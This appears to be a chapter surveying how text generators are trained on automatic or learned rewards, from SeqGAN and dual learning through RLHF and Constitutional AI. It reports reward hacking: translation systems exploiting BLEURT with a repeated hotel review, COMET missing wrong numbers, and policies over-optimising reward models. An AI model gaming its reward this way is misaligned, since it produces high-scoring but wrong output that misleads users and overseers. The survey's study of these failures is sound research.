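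Yu, Zhang and colleagues explain in *SeqGAN* (2016) that a slight change to a word probably doesn't correspond to any other word in the vocabulary. Image generators avoid this problem because a pixel can become slightly brighter.

The remedy is the rule behind on-policy distillation, applied here to a whole sentence. Researchers call it the policy gradient:

∇E[r(y)] = E[(r(y) − b) · ∇ log π(y|x)]

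Training makes a sentence y more likely if its score r(y) is above a typical score b, and less likely if r(y) is below b. If two translations score 0.8 and 0.6 and b is 0.7, the first gets a weight of 0.1 and the second −0.1. Without b, training would make each translation more likely whenever the model sampled it, and would shift probability toward the better one only over many samples.

The formula doesn't contain the derivative of the score r, so r can come from a person, a fixed rule or another neural network. Early work used BLEU and ROUGE, which both need a reference text. Yu and colleagues note that there may be no ready-made score for poems or chatbot replies.

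### Two translation models that check each other

Xia, He and colleagues (2016), in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, wanted to train translation models on text in a single language, which is almost unlimited, because human translations are expensive. They used two translation models, one for each direction, and a language model for each language. A round that begins with an English sentence s has four steps:

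1. The first model translates s into French and keeps its two most probable translations.
2. The French language model scores each translation m for fluency. The score r₁ is the logarithm of the probability it gives to m.
3. The second model computes how likely it would be to turn m back into the original sentence. This score is r₂ = log P(s|m).
4. Both translation models update, and the next round begins with a French sentence.

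The combined reward is

r = α · r₁ + (1 − α) · r₂

with α = 0.005. Suppose r₁ is −60 and r₂ is −20. The reward is then −0.3 − 19.9 = −20.2. If the French were much clumsier, with r₁ at −80, the reward would fall by only 0.1, while an equal drop in r₂ would cost 19.9. The second translation model therefore supplies nearly all of the signal.

The first model never receives a correct French sentence, so it learns from the reward by policy gradient. The second learns by ordinary supervised training, with the first model's French as input and the original English, which is a real sentence, as the target.

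That second update is essentially back-translation, a simpler method that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch introduced in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data* (2015). To improve an English-to-French system, for example, a developer machine-translates real French sentences into English and adds the resulting pairs to the training data. Ordinary self-training uses the machine's guesses as labels, but back-translation uses them as inputs, so the system still learns to write French from French that people wrote. However, the method doesn't score the pairs, so a badly translated one counts as much as a good one.

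Xia and colleagues compared the methods on English and French. They started from models trained on either 12 million human-translated sentence pairs or a tenth of them, then gradually replaced the pairs with news text in one language. The numbers are BLEU scores:

| Training | English to French, all pairs | French to English, all pairs | English to French, 10% of pairs | French to English, 10% of pairs |
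|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs only | 29.92 | 27.49 | 25.32 | 22.27 |
| With back-translation | 30.40 | 27.66 | 25.63 | 23.24 |
| Dual learning | 32.06 | 29.78 | 28.73 | 27.50 |

Dual learning with 10% of the pairs matched ordinary training on all of them from French to English, but remained more than a point behind from English to French. Xia and colleagues think back-translation gained so little because the machine-made pairs were poor. But Sennrich and colleagues reported substantial gains in all their own tests, so this comparison may understate how well back-translation can work.

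The standard of quality in this experiment came from text corpora, and nobody rated the translations. The news text determined what the language models scored as fluent and supplied the sentences to recover. Both translation models first learned what words mean from the human-translated pairs.

The second model can recover the original sentence from a wrong translation. If the first model translates "We sat on the bank" with *banque*, the French word for a financial bank, the second can turn *banque* back into "bank", and the wrong translation earns nearly full reward. The results are consistent with some of this happening. With 10% of the pairs, the BLEU score for translating English into French and back rose from 28.28 to 48.94, a much larger gain than in either single direction. This is probably because the two models had adapted to each other as well as to the languages.

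### Judges that detect machine-written text

Another way to score text without human raters is to train a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell human text from machine text. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 and which first succeeded with images. Like a spam filter, the discriminator sorts its inputs into two classes, here real examples from a corpus and the generator's latest output. The generator's reward is the probability the discriminator gives that the generated text is real.

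SeqGAN applied this to text with the policy gradient. A discriminator can score only finished text, so Yu and colleagues rewarded each word by having the generator complete the sentence from that point several times and averaging the completions' scores. They trained one system on 16,394 classical Chinese poems of four lines each, then asked 70 experts which of 60 poems people had written. The experts attributed SeqGAN's poems to a person about 54% of the time, compared with 42% for a model with only supervised training and 60% for real poems. The result is encouraging but not very precise, because the test used only 20 poems of each kind.

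Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, trained a chatbot on film subtitles in a similar way. In 200 test cases, human judges preferred its reply 62% of the time and an earlier system's reply 18% of the time. For three-turn conversations, the figures were 72% and 10%. Preliminary experiments with translation showed no clear improvement. Li and colleagues suspect that the method helps most when many outputs would be acceptable, as in conversation.

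Training was fragile because the generator and the discriminator had to improve at a similar pace. When Yu and colleagues updated the generator many times for each update of the discriminator, the discriminator didn't improve fast enough and its scores became misleading. Li and colleagues describe the opposite failure, in which the discriminator becomes too accurate. If it gives every machine reply a probability of 0.01, the typical score b is also 0.01, r − b is zero for every reply, and the generator has nothing to learn from. The low scores indicate that its replies are bad, but it is very unlikely to produce a good one by chance.

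In their experiments, the generator's perplexity rose sharply after a few hours. They fixed this by alternating reward-based training with supervised training on human replies, which kept the generator close to human text. The penalty that Stiennon and colleagues later subtracted from their reward had a similar effect.

Both systems used a corpus as the standard of quality. A subtitle counted as a good reply because a person had written it, even if it was dull or rude. A reply could also fool a discriminator without being good. Li and colleagues trained separate discriminators to evaluate chatbots. A model that picked its words at random according to their probabilities fooled one of them 37% of the time, compared with 10% for their best adversarially trained chatbot, even though the randomly sampled replies were sometimes incoherent or ungrammatical. The researchers therefore added a second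 test, which checked whether a classifier could distinguish a chatbot's replies from human replies to unrelated messages. Random sampling did much worse on this test.

### An entailment classifier as the judge of a summary

A summary shouldn't state anything that the original text doesn't support. Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, turned this requirement into a reward by borrowing a classifier from another task. It had learned from two large collections of sentence pairs to decide whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the second follows from the first. (BLEURT later used such a classifier for one of its training targets.)

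For each sentence of a summary, the classifier computed the probability that the reference summary entails it. The reward was the average of these probabilities, multiplied by a correction for length:

r = average probability × (tokens in the summary / tokens in the reference)

The correction compensates for the misleadingly high probabilities that very short sentences got. If the reference has 60 tokens, a 15-token summary with an average probability of 0.96 scores 0.24, while a 50-token summary with an average of 0.60 scores 0.50. As written, the formula also favours summaries that are longer than the reference.

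Pasunuru and Bansal also tried checking summaries against the whole article, which would have removed the need for a reference, but this worked less well. They think this is because the classifier had never trained on such long texts. A model borrowed from another task can be unreliable on inputs unlike its training data.

The entailment reward alone had a modest effect on news summaries. Average entailment, as measured by the same classifier, rose from 27.2% to 29.0%, and ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest shared sequence of words, rose from 36.07 to 36.44. Adding a second reward, a form of ROUGE that weighted words by their importance as judged by another trained model, raised ROUGE-L to 37.10. Training alternated between the two rewards from one batch of examples to the next, so the researchers didn't have to decide how much each should count.

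Online workers compared 100 of the resulting summaries with those of an earlier system. They judged the new ones more relevant in 55 cases and less relevant in 34. The comparison tested both rewards together, so it doesn't show how much the entailment classifier contributed. The standard for a good summary came partly from the classifier's training set, whose sentence pairs were unrelated to summaries, and partly from the people who wrote the references.

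### Rewards learned from human ratings

Quality estimation models already predicted human corrections without a reference, which made them a plausible source of rewards for translation. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) report that nobody had yet used these models to train a translation system directly. The researchers instead built their own reward model from ratings.

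In an earlier study, Kreutzer and others had collected 148,000 user ratings of translated product titles, on a five-star scale, from an online marketplace. Training on them brought no real improvement, apparently because the ratings were too unreliable. The new study used far fewer ratings, collected more carefully. Sixteen students fluent in German and English rated 800 translations of sentences from TED talks on a five-point scale, and 14 compared the same translations in 400 pairs.

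Agreement was low either way. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.24 for comparisons and 0.28 for ratings, after the researchers corrected for some students being more generous than others. They trained one reward model on the ratings with squared error and another on the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula. Each took only the German sentence and its translation as input. To stop the models from memorising so few examples, the researchers mixed in about 90,000 other translations scored with BLEU. These accounted for around 80% of the examples processed during training, so the reward reflected BLEU as well as human judgments.

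Kreutzer and colleagues found that the reward models' scores correlated only weakly with TER, which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference. The correlation was −0.22 for the model trained on ratings and −0.13 for the one trained on comparisons. The sign is negative because good translations need fewer edits. The researchers didn't measure how well either model agreed with people on new translations.

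Even so, both reward models raised the translation system's BLEU score, from 27.0 to 28.1 with the ratings model and to 27.8 with the comparisons model. Training the system directly on the 800 ratings raised it only to 27.5. A reward model can score as many new translations as the system produces, and this seems to have made up for its errors. With a reward model trained on BLEU scores for the same 800 translations, instead of the students' ratings, the system reached 28.2. No one evaluated the final translations by hand, however, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have preferred them.

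*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) trained a reward model on human ratings of finished summaries. The ratings came from an existing collection of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, in which five online workers had rated each summary. The reward model used BERT to turn the article and the summary into vectors, and a small network on top learned to predict which of two summaries the workers had rated higher. The loss was again based on Bradley and Terry's formula. It worked slightly better than squared error, whereas Kreutzer and colleagues had found the reverse for translation.

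The reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.505 with the human ratings, compared with 0.290 for ROUGE-1, the single-word version of ROUGE. Böhm and colleagues argue that a metric should rank texts of every quality, whereas a reward mainly has to separate the best texts from the mediocre ones. The learned reward was also better at this, since 56% of the summaries it classed as good had received high human ratings, compared with 39% for ROUGE-1.

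They then trained two summarisation systems on the learned reward, without involving raters. The more informative test changed only the reward. Three people rated summaries of 20 articles from 1 to 3, and the average was 2.20 with the learned reward and 1.75 with ROUGE, although ROUGE scores were slightly lower with the learned reward. In the other test, five people rated summaries of 30 articles and gave the system trained on the learned reward 2.52, compared with 2.27 and 1.66 for two earlier systems. But these systems differed in more than their rewards, and the new one also received a hand-set bonus for choosing an article's opening sentences.

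These tests were small, and the learned reward controlled only which sentences the systems selected. In the first test, a separate model rewrote the selected sentences without any reward, so it could still make errors such as attributing to the boxer Floyd Mayweather a promise his opponent had made.

### The step to RLHF

In September 2019, the same month that Böhm and colleagues posted their paper, a team at OpenAI published a very similar method. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a reward model on human choices and then trained a text generator on its scores. Stiennon and colleagues followed a year later. The four projects compare as follows:

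| Project | Human judgements | Reward model built on | What kept the generator near familiar text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues | Ratings of 800 translations | A small neural network | Low randomness when sampling translations |
| Böhm and colleagues | Ratings of 2,500 summaries | BERT, with its parameters frozen | Choice limited to sentences from the article |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Up to 60,000 choices among four summaries | GPT-2, with 774 million parameters | A penalty for drifting from the starting model |
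| Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 choices between two summaries | A model in the style of GPT-3, with up to 6.7 billion parameters | The same penalty |

In all four projects, raters set the standard of quality, although BLEU also played a large part in the translation experiment. Ziegler and colleagues added a general language model as the starting point for both the generator and the reward model. They also collected new choices from raters as the generator changed, so that the reward model would keep up with it. They took their penalty for drift from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues.

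One of their preliminary experiments is even closer to AI feedback. The task was to continue a passage from a book in a positive tone. Before using human choices, they trained a classifier to recognise positive Amazon reviews and used it in place of the labellers, with the highest-scoring continuation always chosen. They trained a reward model on these choices, then used it to train a generator. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the generator scored almost as high on the classifier as one trained directly on the classifier's scores.

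This is the basic pipeline of RLAIF, with a small classifier in the role later filled by a language model. But Ziegler and colleagues used it only to check their method on a problem with a known answer. The classifier was also a poor substitute for people. In 77% of comparisons, labellers preferred continuations from a generator trained on 5,000 human choices to those from one trained with the review classifier. The qualities that make a product review positive apparently differ somewhat from those people look for in a cheerful story.

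Human judges also had weaknesses. The summarisation model, trained on 60,000 of their choices, learned mostly to copy. It took whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Labellers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, but they liked a program that copied the first three sentences slightly better. Copying keeps a summary accurate and is quick to check for, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked for little else. When choosing among four Reddit summaries, labellers agreed with the researchers 46% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time.

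Stiennon and colleagues responded mainly by changing how they worked with labellers. They sent out comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, which made quality easier to control. They also trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their choices. Labellers spent thousands of hours producing the training data. Larger models also helped. Doubling the reward model's size improved its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for doubling the number of comparisons.

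They also measured over-optimisation directly by training a series of policies against an early version of the reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties for drift, and asking labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Quality rose at first and then fell, while the quality predicted by the reward model stayed high. With the weakest penalties, summaries with higher scores were worse. When they instead generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest score, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with any of the reward models.

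Part of the reason may be that simple measures stop working as the text improves. ROUGE matched labellers' preferences on about 57% of pairs of summaries from supervised models, but only about 50%, the level of chance, on pairs from the model trained with human feedback. On those pairs, the probability a supervised model assigned to a summary did no better than ROUGE, while the reward model still matched labellers' preferences 62% of the time.

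The reward model was biased towards longer summaries, which its overall accuracy could hide. When labellers made small edits to improve a summary, the larger reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people did (84.1%). When the edits made the summary shorter, it preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. The trained policies also wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length reduced their lead over the human-written ones by about five points.

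## What happened when translation systems were optimised for BLEURT and COMET

A metric can agree well with human raters on ordinary translations and still give high scores to a few terrible ones. This does little harm when researchers only compare finished systems, because few systems produce those translations. It matters more when a system searches for translations that score highly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the proxy score lowers the true one. For translation, the proxy score is the metric's, and the true score is the one careful human raters would give.

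From 2021, researchers optimised translation systems for BLEURT and COMET. Some systems improved modestly, but one translated more than a third of its test sentences as praise for a hotel.

### Two ways to optimise for a metric

Minimum risk training changes the translation model. For each source sentence x, the model produces a short list S of candidate translations and the metric scores them against the reference. Training then minimises

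L(θ) = −Σ_{y∈S} R(y) · p(y|x) / Σ_{y′∈S} p(y′|x)

R(y) is the metric's score for candidate y, and p(y|x) is the probability the model gives it. The division makes the candidates' probabilities add up to 1, so the loss is minus their average score, weighted by probability. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 after the division and scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4. The average is 0.6. Training makes the second candidate more likely and the third less likely, but doesn't push the first either way because its score equals the average. This is close to the policy gradient, except that researchers can compute the average exactly because the list is short.

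Minimum Bayes risk decoding leaves the model alone and changes which translation it delivers. The model samples a set H of candidates, and the metric scores each one against the others as if they were references. The candidate with the highest average wins:

ŷ = argmax_{h∈H} (1/|H|) Σ_{y∈H} u(h, y)

Here u(h, y) is the metric's score for h with y as the reference. Suppose candidate translations A and B score 0.8 against each other, A and C 0.6, and B and C 0.3. The averages are 0.70 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.45 for C, so the method selects A. If the samples resemble what human translators might write, a candidate that agrees with them should also agree with a human reference. The method requires a lot of computation, since 1,000 candidates require a million comparisons for each source sentence.

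### Gains with BLEURT

Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, wanted to know whether training on BLEURT would improve translations or only produce meaningless text with high scores. They used a cheaper relative of minimum risk training. The system produced ten candidates for each sentence, and training raised the probability of the one with the highest BLEURT score relative to the one with the lowest. They tested translation from four languages into English:

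| Source language | BLEURT before | BLEURT after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.167 | 0.195 | 30.2 | 28.9 |
| Romanian | 0.069 | 0.077 | 34.1 | 34.2 |
| Russian | 0.086 | 0.155 | 34.2 | 33.1 |
| Japanese | 0.154 | 0.202 | 28.8 | 20.8 |

BLEURT rose by more than 10% in every case and by 80% for Russian. These percentages make the changes look larger than they were, because the average starting scores were close to zero, while scores for individual translations had a standard deviation of 0.48.

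Online workers compared the translations for every language except Romanian. They judged that the BLEURT-trained system covered more of the content than the original system in 23% of cases and less in 17%. They rated its adequacy, or how well a translation matches the intended meaning, higher in 24% of cases and lower in 22%, and its fluency higher as often as lower. Shu and colleagues conclude that adequacy and coverage tended to improve. But there were at most 150 comparisons, so the difference in adequacy was about three translations. A system trained on BLEU beat the original on adequacy by a wider margin, 26% to 16%.

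The researchers also examined 40 translations whose BLEURT scores had risen sharply while their BLEU scores fell. They judged 25 of them better than the original system's versions and 5 worse. Lower BLEU scores therefore didn't necessarily mean worse translations, and training on BLEURT hadn't produced gibberish.

Donato, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *MAD for Robust Reinforcement Learning in Machine Translation*, found a similar trade-off in German-to-English translation. Their system scored 62.3 on BLEURT and 29.5 on BLEU when trained on BLEURT, and 58.6 on BLEURT and 32.1 on BLEU when trained on BLEU. Training on an average of six metrics gave 59.9 on BLEURT and 32.2 on BLEU, which kept the full BLEU score and about a third of the BLEURT gain.

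The best evidence from human evaluation that learned metrics can improve translation quality comes from decoding. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) sampled 1,000 translations per sentence and chose among them with several metrics. Professional translators then marked the errors, scoring most minor errors 1 point and major errors 5. From English to German, the average was 2.03 points per segment with beam search, 1.57 with one version of BLEURT and 1.66 with a newer one. BLEU fell from 34.3 with beam search to 29.2 and 25.4 respectively. From German to English, the error score also fell, but only from 0.35 to about 0.3.

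The German translations chosen with the newer BLEURT were very different from the model's usual beam search output. Their average log-probability was −24.4, compared with −11.5 for beam search, a difference of a factor of about 400,000 in probability. Translations chosen with BLEU, chrF or YiSi were much closer to the beam search output. The error score improved slightly with BLEU, to 1.86, but got worse with chrF (2.14) and YiSi (2.45).

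Two further tests by Freitag and colleagues went badly. In one, which used a translation model about a quarter of the size, choosing translations by BLEURT raised the BLEURT score slightly, from 69.7 to 70.5, but professional ratings fell from 4.31 to 3.55 on a scale from 0 to 6. The smaller model's samples were apparently too poor to use in place of reference translations.

The other test replaced the comparisons between candidates with a quality estimation version of COMET, which scores a translation using only the source. The rating fell to 3.44, compared with 4.47 for beam search, and some of the chosen translations had nothing to do with the source. Minimum Bayes risk decoding usually rejects a bizarre candidate because it differs from the rest, but quality estimation scores each candidate separately, so a bizarre one is chosen if it has the highest score.

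### The hotel review

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, applied minimum risk training with six metrics and six translation directions. When they trained an English-to-German system on BLEURT, its BLEURT score rose by 15% while its BLEU score fell to zero. Across the 3,003 test sentences, the system produced one passage praising a hotel's location and helpful staff 689 times, and a nearly identical passage 386 times. The German also contains an invented word, "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "help-helpful".

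Yan and colleagues call this a universal translation because it gets a high score whatever the reference is. BLEURT gave it 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when it was the single letter "a". Training is especially likely to push a system toward a text like this, because the system can produce it without using the source.

The damage depended heavily on the direction of translation. The table shows the changes after training on BLEURT. COMET scores can fall by more than 100% because they can be negative.

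| Direction | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
| English to Chinese | +29.0% | −96.8% | −349% |
| English to Finnish | +2.2% | −51.2% | −8.0% |
| German to English | +0.4% | −1.3% | +2.6% |
| Chinese to English | +1.7% | −7.1% | +12.0% |
| Finnish to English | +0.3% | −3.7% | +1.0% |

This largely reconciles the result with that of Shu and colleagues, who only tested translation into English. In both studies, training systems to translate into English raised BLEURT without a collapse and usually lowered BLEU somewhat.

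COMET was a much more robust training target. Training on it for English-to-German translation raised COMET by 13% and BLEURT by 2%, while BLEU fell by 15%, its largest drop in any translation direction. BARTScore, which scores a text by the probability a language model gives it, did worst. Training on it caused a collapse in five of the six directions, and one German-to-English system output "Mallorca!" over and over for many sentences.

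Yan and colleagues trace the hotel passage to the translation system's training data, which contained many hotel reviews. Minimum risk training can only reinforce a translation that appears among the candidates, and a system that has seen many reviews is more likely to produce one. They also suggest that BLEURT's own training data, including its synthetic sentences, made it score such text too highly, though this is harder to confirm. The reviews were in both languages, yet the German-to-English system never collapsed, so the number of reviews can't be the whole explanation. BLEURT originally graded only English, and its scores for German were probably less reliable.

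One remedy was to mix in the ordinary word-by-word loss on human translations:

L = λ · L_MRT + (1 − λ) · L_NLL

L_MRT is the minimum risk loss and L_NLL is the ordinary negative log-likelihood loss. The best results came with λ at 0.4 or 0.6, where BLEURT and COMET scores rose and the overlap metrics stayed stable. Li and colleagues had stabilised their chatbot in much the same way.

The other remedy was to combine two metrics, so that a translation had to score well on both. Training on BLEURT together with either BERTScore or COMET eliminated the repeated sentences. Training on BLEURT and COMET together raised COMET by about 14.5%, slightly more than training on COMET alone. But the researchers checked both remedies only with automatic metrics, and they point out that this method can't find a flaw that all the metrics share.

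### Wrong numbers and names

COMET's weaknesses were less obvious. To look for them, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, sampled 100 translations per sentence between German and English, used COMET to choose the best one, and read the chosen translations. One changed the year a musician had left his band from 1970 to 1980. Another misspelled the name of the Algerian president, Tebboune, as "Tebboene".

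When BLEU was used to choose among candidate translations, 4.4% of all the numbers in the source or the translation were wrong. The figure was 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with a 2021 version trained on detailed error annotations. For most of these errors, the other candidates had the right number.

Amrhein and Sennrich made small changes to good translations and recorded how far the COMET score fell. Changes to ordinary nouns lowered it by 0.23 on average, changes to names by 0.07 and changes to numbers by 0.04. The penalties were larger when they used human translations as references instead of samples, but the order was the same, even though a wrong number matters most to a reader who needs a date or a dose.

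Amrhein and Sennrich then tried to make COMET more sensitive to wrong numbers and names by retraining it. They added about 61,000 synthetic examples with such errors to the 640,000 original ones and lowered the ratings of the corrupted translations. The strongest version became more sensitive to several kinds of error and agreed with human ratings about as well as before. But a changed digit still lowered its score much less than a changed letter in a noun. From English to German, a score for matching numbers rose only from 89.1 to 90.2, compared with 95.7 for plain beam search. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the language model inside COMET represents different numbers in very similar ways, which a little extra training may not undo.

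### Quality estimation as a reward

Quality estimation needs no reference translation, so it can supply a reward even for text that nobody has translated. In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) had a system generate eight translations of each sentence, then trained it on the one with the highest quality estimate. ReST was similar but selected translations using a threshold. They tested two translation models on two groups of languages. In three of the four combinations, the reward kept rising while BLEURT, their independent check, eventually fell.

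The reward model gave high scores to some simple errors. A correct English translation of a Chinese heading about drinking Red Label whisky scored 2.84. The same heading followed by five invented drinking tips scored 5.60, and a translation into German instead of English scored 4.58. Such errors were rare at first, but each round of training made them more common.

He and colleagues added a rule that rejected translations in the wrong language or of implausible length. In the worst case, which involved Ukrainian, Czech and English, the BLEURT score had fallen from 59.4 to 41.4 without the rule, but it rose to 65.9 once the rule was added. Human comparisons also confirmed that the corrected method improved translations. However, a rule can only catch errors that somebody has thought of, and the researchers note that invented content remains hard to detect.

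In that worst case, COMET's score rose from 71.2 to 73.6 even as the system wrote increasingly in the wrong language. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) help explain this in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*. When they gave COMET English sentences with Russian references but Ukrainian translations, the average score was 0.80, compared with 0.85 for Russian translations. Fluent but unrelated Russian sentences scored 0.46, and even empty translations scored 0.32. COMET was trained mostly on real attempts at translation, so its training data probably included few examples of these failures.

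Newer metrics still have this problem. *Mending the Holes* (2026) gives more examples of bad translations that MetricX gives good scores, and reports that reinforcement learning exploits them.

### Judging a system with the metric it was tuned on

A metric's score means little for a translation produced using that metric. Many researchers therefore chose translations with one metric and evaluated them with another. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested whether this was enough to avoid biased scores. They sampled 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro, chose among them with different metrics and had human raters mark errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs.

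Decoding with a single learned metric was generally no better than greedy decoding, and sometimes significantly worse, even though scores on other learned metrics still improved. For example, raters judged translations chosen with the quality estimation version of MetricX to be worse than those from greedy decoding, but six other learned metrics scored them higher. Evaluating with a different metric doesn't help much if it makes similar mistakes to the one used for decoding.

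In one Chinese example, a seller says that an order hasn't shipped yet but can go out in the afternoon. Decoding with MetricX chose a fluent translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. Minimum Bayes risk decoding doesn't prevent such an error if many candidates contain it, because those candidates raise one another's scores. Majority voting in self-training has the same weakness.

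This seems to contradict the gains that Freitag, a co-author of both papers, had found three years earlier. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the translation systems explain the difference. Older systems produced awkward text, so optimising for a metric that favoured fluency improved their translations. Gemini was already fluent, which left less to gain and made the loss of accuracy more visible. The explanation fits the raters' error counts, although only one rater judged each translation.

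Combining metrics helped again, this time in human evaluation. The best method ranked the candidates by each of several metrics and chose the one with the best average rank. Raters preferred its translations to those from greedy decoding by a statistically significant margin.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call the general problem metric interference. In English-to-Chinese translation, using COMET to choose translations raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4, while BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2. The effect was milder when a metric was used only to select training data. A system trained on examples selected with CometKiwi improved on every metric they tried, so some of the gain was probably real, but systems still tended to do best on the metric used to select their data.

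LLM judges had the same problem. Choosing Chinese-to-English translations with the judge Prometheus 2 raised their average Prometheus 2 score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered their COMET score from 81.6 to 80.8. AI feedback could have this problem too if developers use similar language models for training and evaluation.

Pombal and colleagues correct an inflated score by predicting what it should have been from the scores of many other metrics. They learn the usual relationship between the metrics from systems that weren't tuned on the inflated one. This ranked translations more accurately than leading metrics did on most of the language pairs they tested. A more cautious practice is to add human raters. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) selects translations with one metric, evaluates them with five others, and also uses human judges for English-to-Japanese.

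### The same pattern in RLHF

Reward models aren't necessarily better than translation metrics at judging translations. Gehrmann tested the metric CometKiwi on a set of translation comparisons meant for reward models. CometKiwi did about as well as the two leading models on German and better on Chinese, despite being three years old and much smaller.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as a policy optimises a reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a large reward model played the part of the human labellers, and smaller ones learned from its choices. When the researchers sampled n answers and kept the one with the highest score, quality followed the formula

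R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, quality would peak at 1.0 when choosing among about 150 answers and fall to 0.75 when choosing among about 22,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of the second d. Larger reward models and more comparisons made the decline smaller. Penalising drift from the starting model helped no more than stopping training earlier would, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

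Quality falls only if the reward model gives high scores to some kinds of bad answer, as BLEURT did to the hotel review. Random errors that follow a bell curve can't explain the fall. If they vary as much as true quality does, each extra point of reward still brings half a point of quality on average. Training the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, doesn't prevent the fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's choices are used to measure quality.

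## How AI feedback works, step by step

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, trains a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without human labels for harm. In the first stage, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, and a new model trains on the rewritten answers. The second stage, which Bai and colleagues named RLAIF, is RLHF except that a model, rather than people, compares answers for harmfulness.

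### A model that rewrites its own answers

The researchers started with an assistant they had trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it usually went along with harmful requests. When asked the wifi question, it recommended an app. In the same conversation, the researchers asked it to point out how its last answer was harmful, unethical or illegal, and the assistant named the privacy and legal problems. They then asked it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and it replaced the recommendation with a warning.

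The training example contains only the original question and the rewritten answer, so the new model learns to give the better answer without needing the requests that produced it, much as in context distillation.

Bai and colleagues call each pair of requests a principle. They wrote 16 for this stage. Many are nearly the same, while others cover a particular concern, such as sexism or suitability for young children. The assistant revised each answer four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. In one example, a user wants to steal from a grocery store. The first revision replaced the shoplifting tips with advice about food banks. The fourth criticism was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, and the last revision did not mention the law.

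This stage used 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a language model generated the rest. The researchers fine-tuned a base model on all the revisions and, to keep the new model useful, on the helpful assistant's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts.

The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Later revisions scored higher for harmlessness but lower for helpfulness, according to a reward model trained on human labels. Many of the criticisms were inaccurate or exaggerated, and large models revised about as well without them. Bai and colleagues kept the criticisms because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. But if a model makes much the same revision without a criticism, the criticism is weak evidence of why it changed the answer.

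### Comparisons made by a model

For the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate model, usually a base model, chose between them in the multiple-choice format described at the start. Bai and colleagues wrote another 16 principles for these choices and drew one at random for each comparison. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". A few worked examples in the prompt showed the model how to do the task.

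This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. The researchers mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, fitted one reward model to both, and trained the policy as in RLHF. People still supplied about 43% of the comparisons, and they influenced the rest indirectly, because the assistant that wrote the first answers, criticisms and revisions had learned from human feedback. The researchers chose the principles themselves, in what they describe as a fairly ad hoc way.

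Soft labels worked much better than hard ones, probably because the judge's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated. They were less well calibrated when the judge reasoned in writing before choosing. The reasoning usually ended by naming the answer the judge preferred, so the probability of that answer was close to 1 even in doubtful cases. Bai and colleagues clamped the probabilities, first to between 20% and 80%, which helped slightly, and then to between 40% and 60%, which helped more. Without clamping, the trained models gave more extreme answers.

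Clamping a label from 0.99 to 0.6 reduces the score difference that minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss from about 4.6 to 0.41. When nearly every label is either 0.4 or 0.6, the labels contain hardly more information than hard labels, so the benefit probably came from the smaller differences in reward.

Crowdworkers talked to the models and chose between their answers. They found the models trained with AI feedback more harmless than both the first-stage model and the models trained with RLHF, including one trained on human labels for harm. Written reasoning made the models slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. The new models also explained their objections, whereas the older model often replied that it couldn't answer.

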